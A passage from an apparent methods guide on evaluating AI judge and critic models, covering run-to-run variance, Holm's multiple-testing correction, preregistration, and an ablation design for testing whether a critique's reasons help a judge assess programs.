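Judges can also give different verdicts when they repeat a task. In two runs of Kumar and colleagues' revision experiment, using the same 300 responses and type of report, the share of responses that passed fell by 0.120 in one run and 0.101 in the other. Running the baseline twice shows how much results vary when the protocol stays the same. If the two baseline runs differ in correctness on 15% of items, and adding a component produces a 20% difference from the baseline, the component has changed less than the 20% suggests. Several runs per item would reduce this noise, but they aren't a substitute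 for testing more items.

Testing many components makes false discoveries likely. With 20 independent tests of components that do nothing, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from all m tests and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

Of Elasky and colleagues' five main comparisons, two had p-values below 0.001, and the others had p-values of 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930. The significance limits, in the same order, are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. The three gains pass, and the procedure stops at 0.234 because it exceeds 0.025. The team ran about 30 comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing across all of them.

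Writing down the main comparisons in advance also helps. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and the effect sizes that would count before they evaluated rewritten rubrics, so they couldn't pick the dataset with the best results afterwards. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 specific predictions. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 got the direction of the effect right. The record is in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they wrote it.

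### An example: does the content of a critique matter?

Suppose we have 2,500 short programs, each written for a different problem and each accepted or rejected by human reviewers. One is the earlier program, which should return the largest number in a list but starts from 0. A critic model reads every program once and writes a verdict with reasons. A judge then evaluates every program under six conditions, deciding each time whether to accept it.

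| Condition | What the judge reads besides the problem and the program |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Neutral text | Reminders to check the program, as long as a typical critique |
| Verdict alone | "The critic rejects this program" |
| Borrowed reasons | The critic's verdict on this program, with its reasons from another program |
| Full critique | The same verdict, with "On [−3, −1] it returns 0, but the answer is −1" |
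| Vote | Nothing, but several independent runs vote |

The borrowed reasons should be about as long as the ones they replace and come from a program on which the critic reached the same verdict. Otherwise the judge might read "The critic rejects this program" followed by praise. The vote should use as much compute as the critic and the judge together. If a critic call uses four times as much compute as a judge call, the vote should combine five judge calls.

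The researchers choose the wording for each condition using a few hundred other programs, use the same parser throughout, and run the calls from all conditions in random order. They plan to compare the full critique with each of four other conditions: the answer alone, the verdict alone, the borrowed reasons and the vote. With four comparisons, the strictest significance threshold under Holm's correction is 0.0125, which raises the critical value in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.50. Detecting a 3-point difference then requires about 2,500 programs if the two conditions differ in correctness on 20% of them.

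| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The full critique beats both the verdict alone and the borrowed reasons | The critic's reasons about this program help |
| The full critique, the borrowed reasons and the verdict alone tie, and all beat neutral text | The judge follows the critic's verdict, so a one-word critic would do |
| The full critique and the borrowed reasons tie, and both beat the verdict alone | An argument persuades the judge whether or not it fits the program |
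| The full critique, the borrowed reasons and neutral text tie, and all beat the answer alone | The judge benefits from extra text or a reminder to check |
| The full critique and the vote tie, and both beat the answer alone | The critique helps, but voting gives the same gain for the same money |
| The full critique does worse than the answer alone | The critique misleads the judge or makes it too harsh or too lenient, which its acceptance rates can help to show |

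Concluding that the full critique and the verdict alone perform about equally well requires a narrow interval around zero for the difference between them. If the interval runs from −1 to +5 points, the reasons in the critique may still be valuable, and the experiment was too small to tell.

The programs on which the critic was wrong are worth analyzing separately. A judge that copies the critic's verdict will be wrong on all of them, whether or not it sees the critic's reasons. If the judge makes fewer mistakes on these programs with the full critique than with the verdict alone, it is using the reasons to catch the critic's errors. If it makes more, the reasons are making wrong verdicts more convincing. The average over all programs could hide this effect when the critic is usually right.
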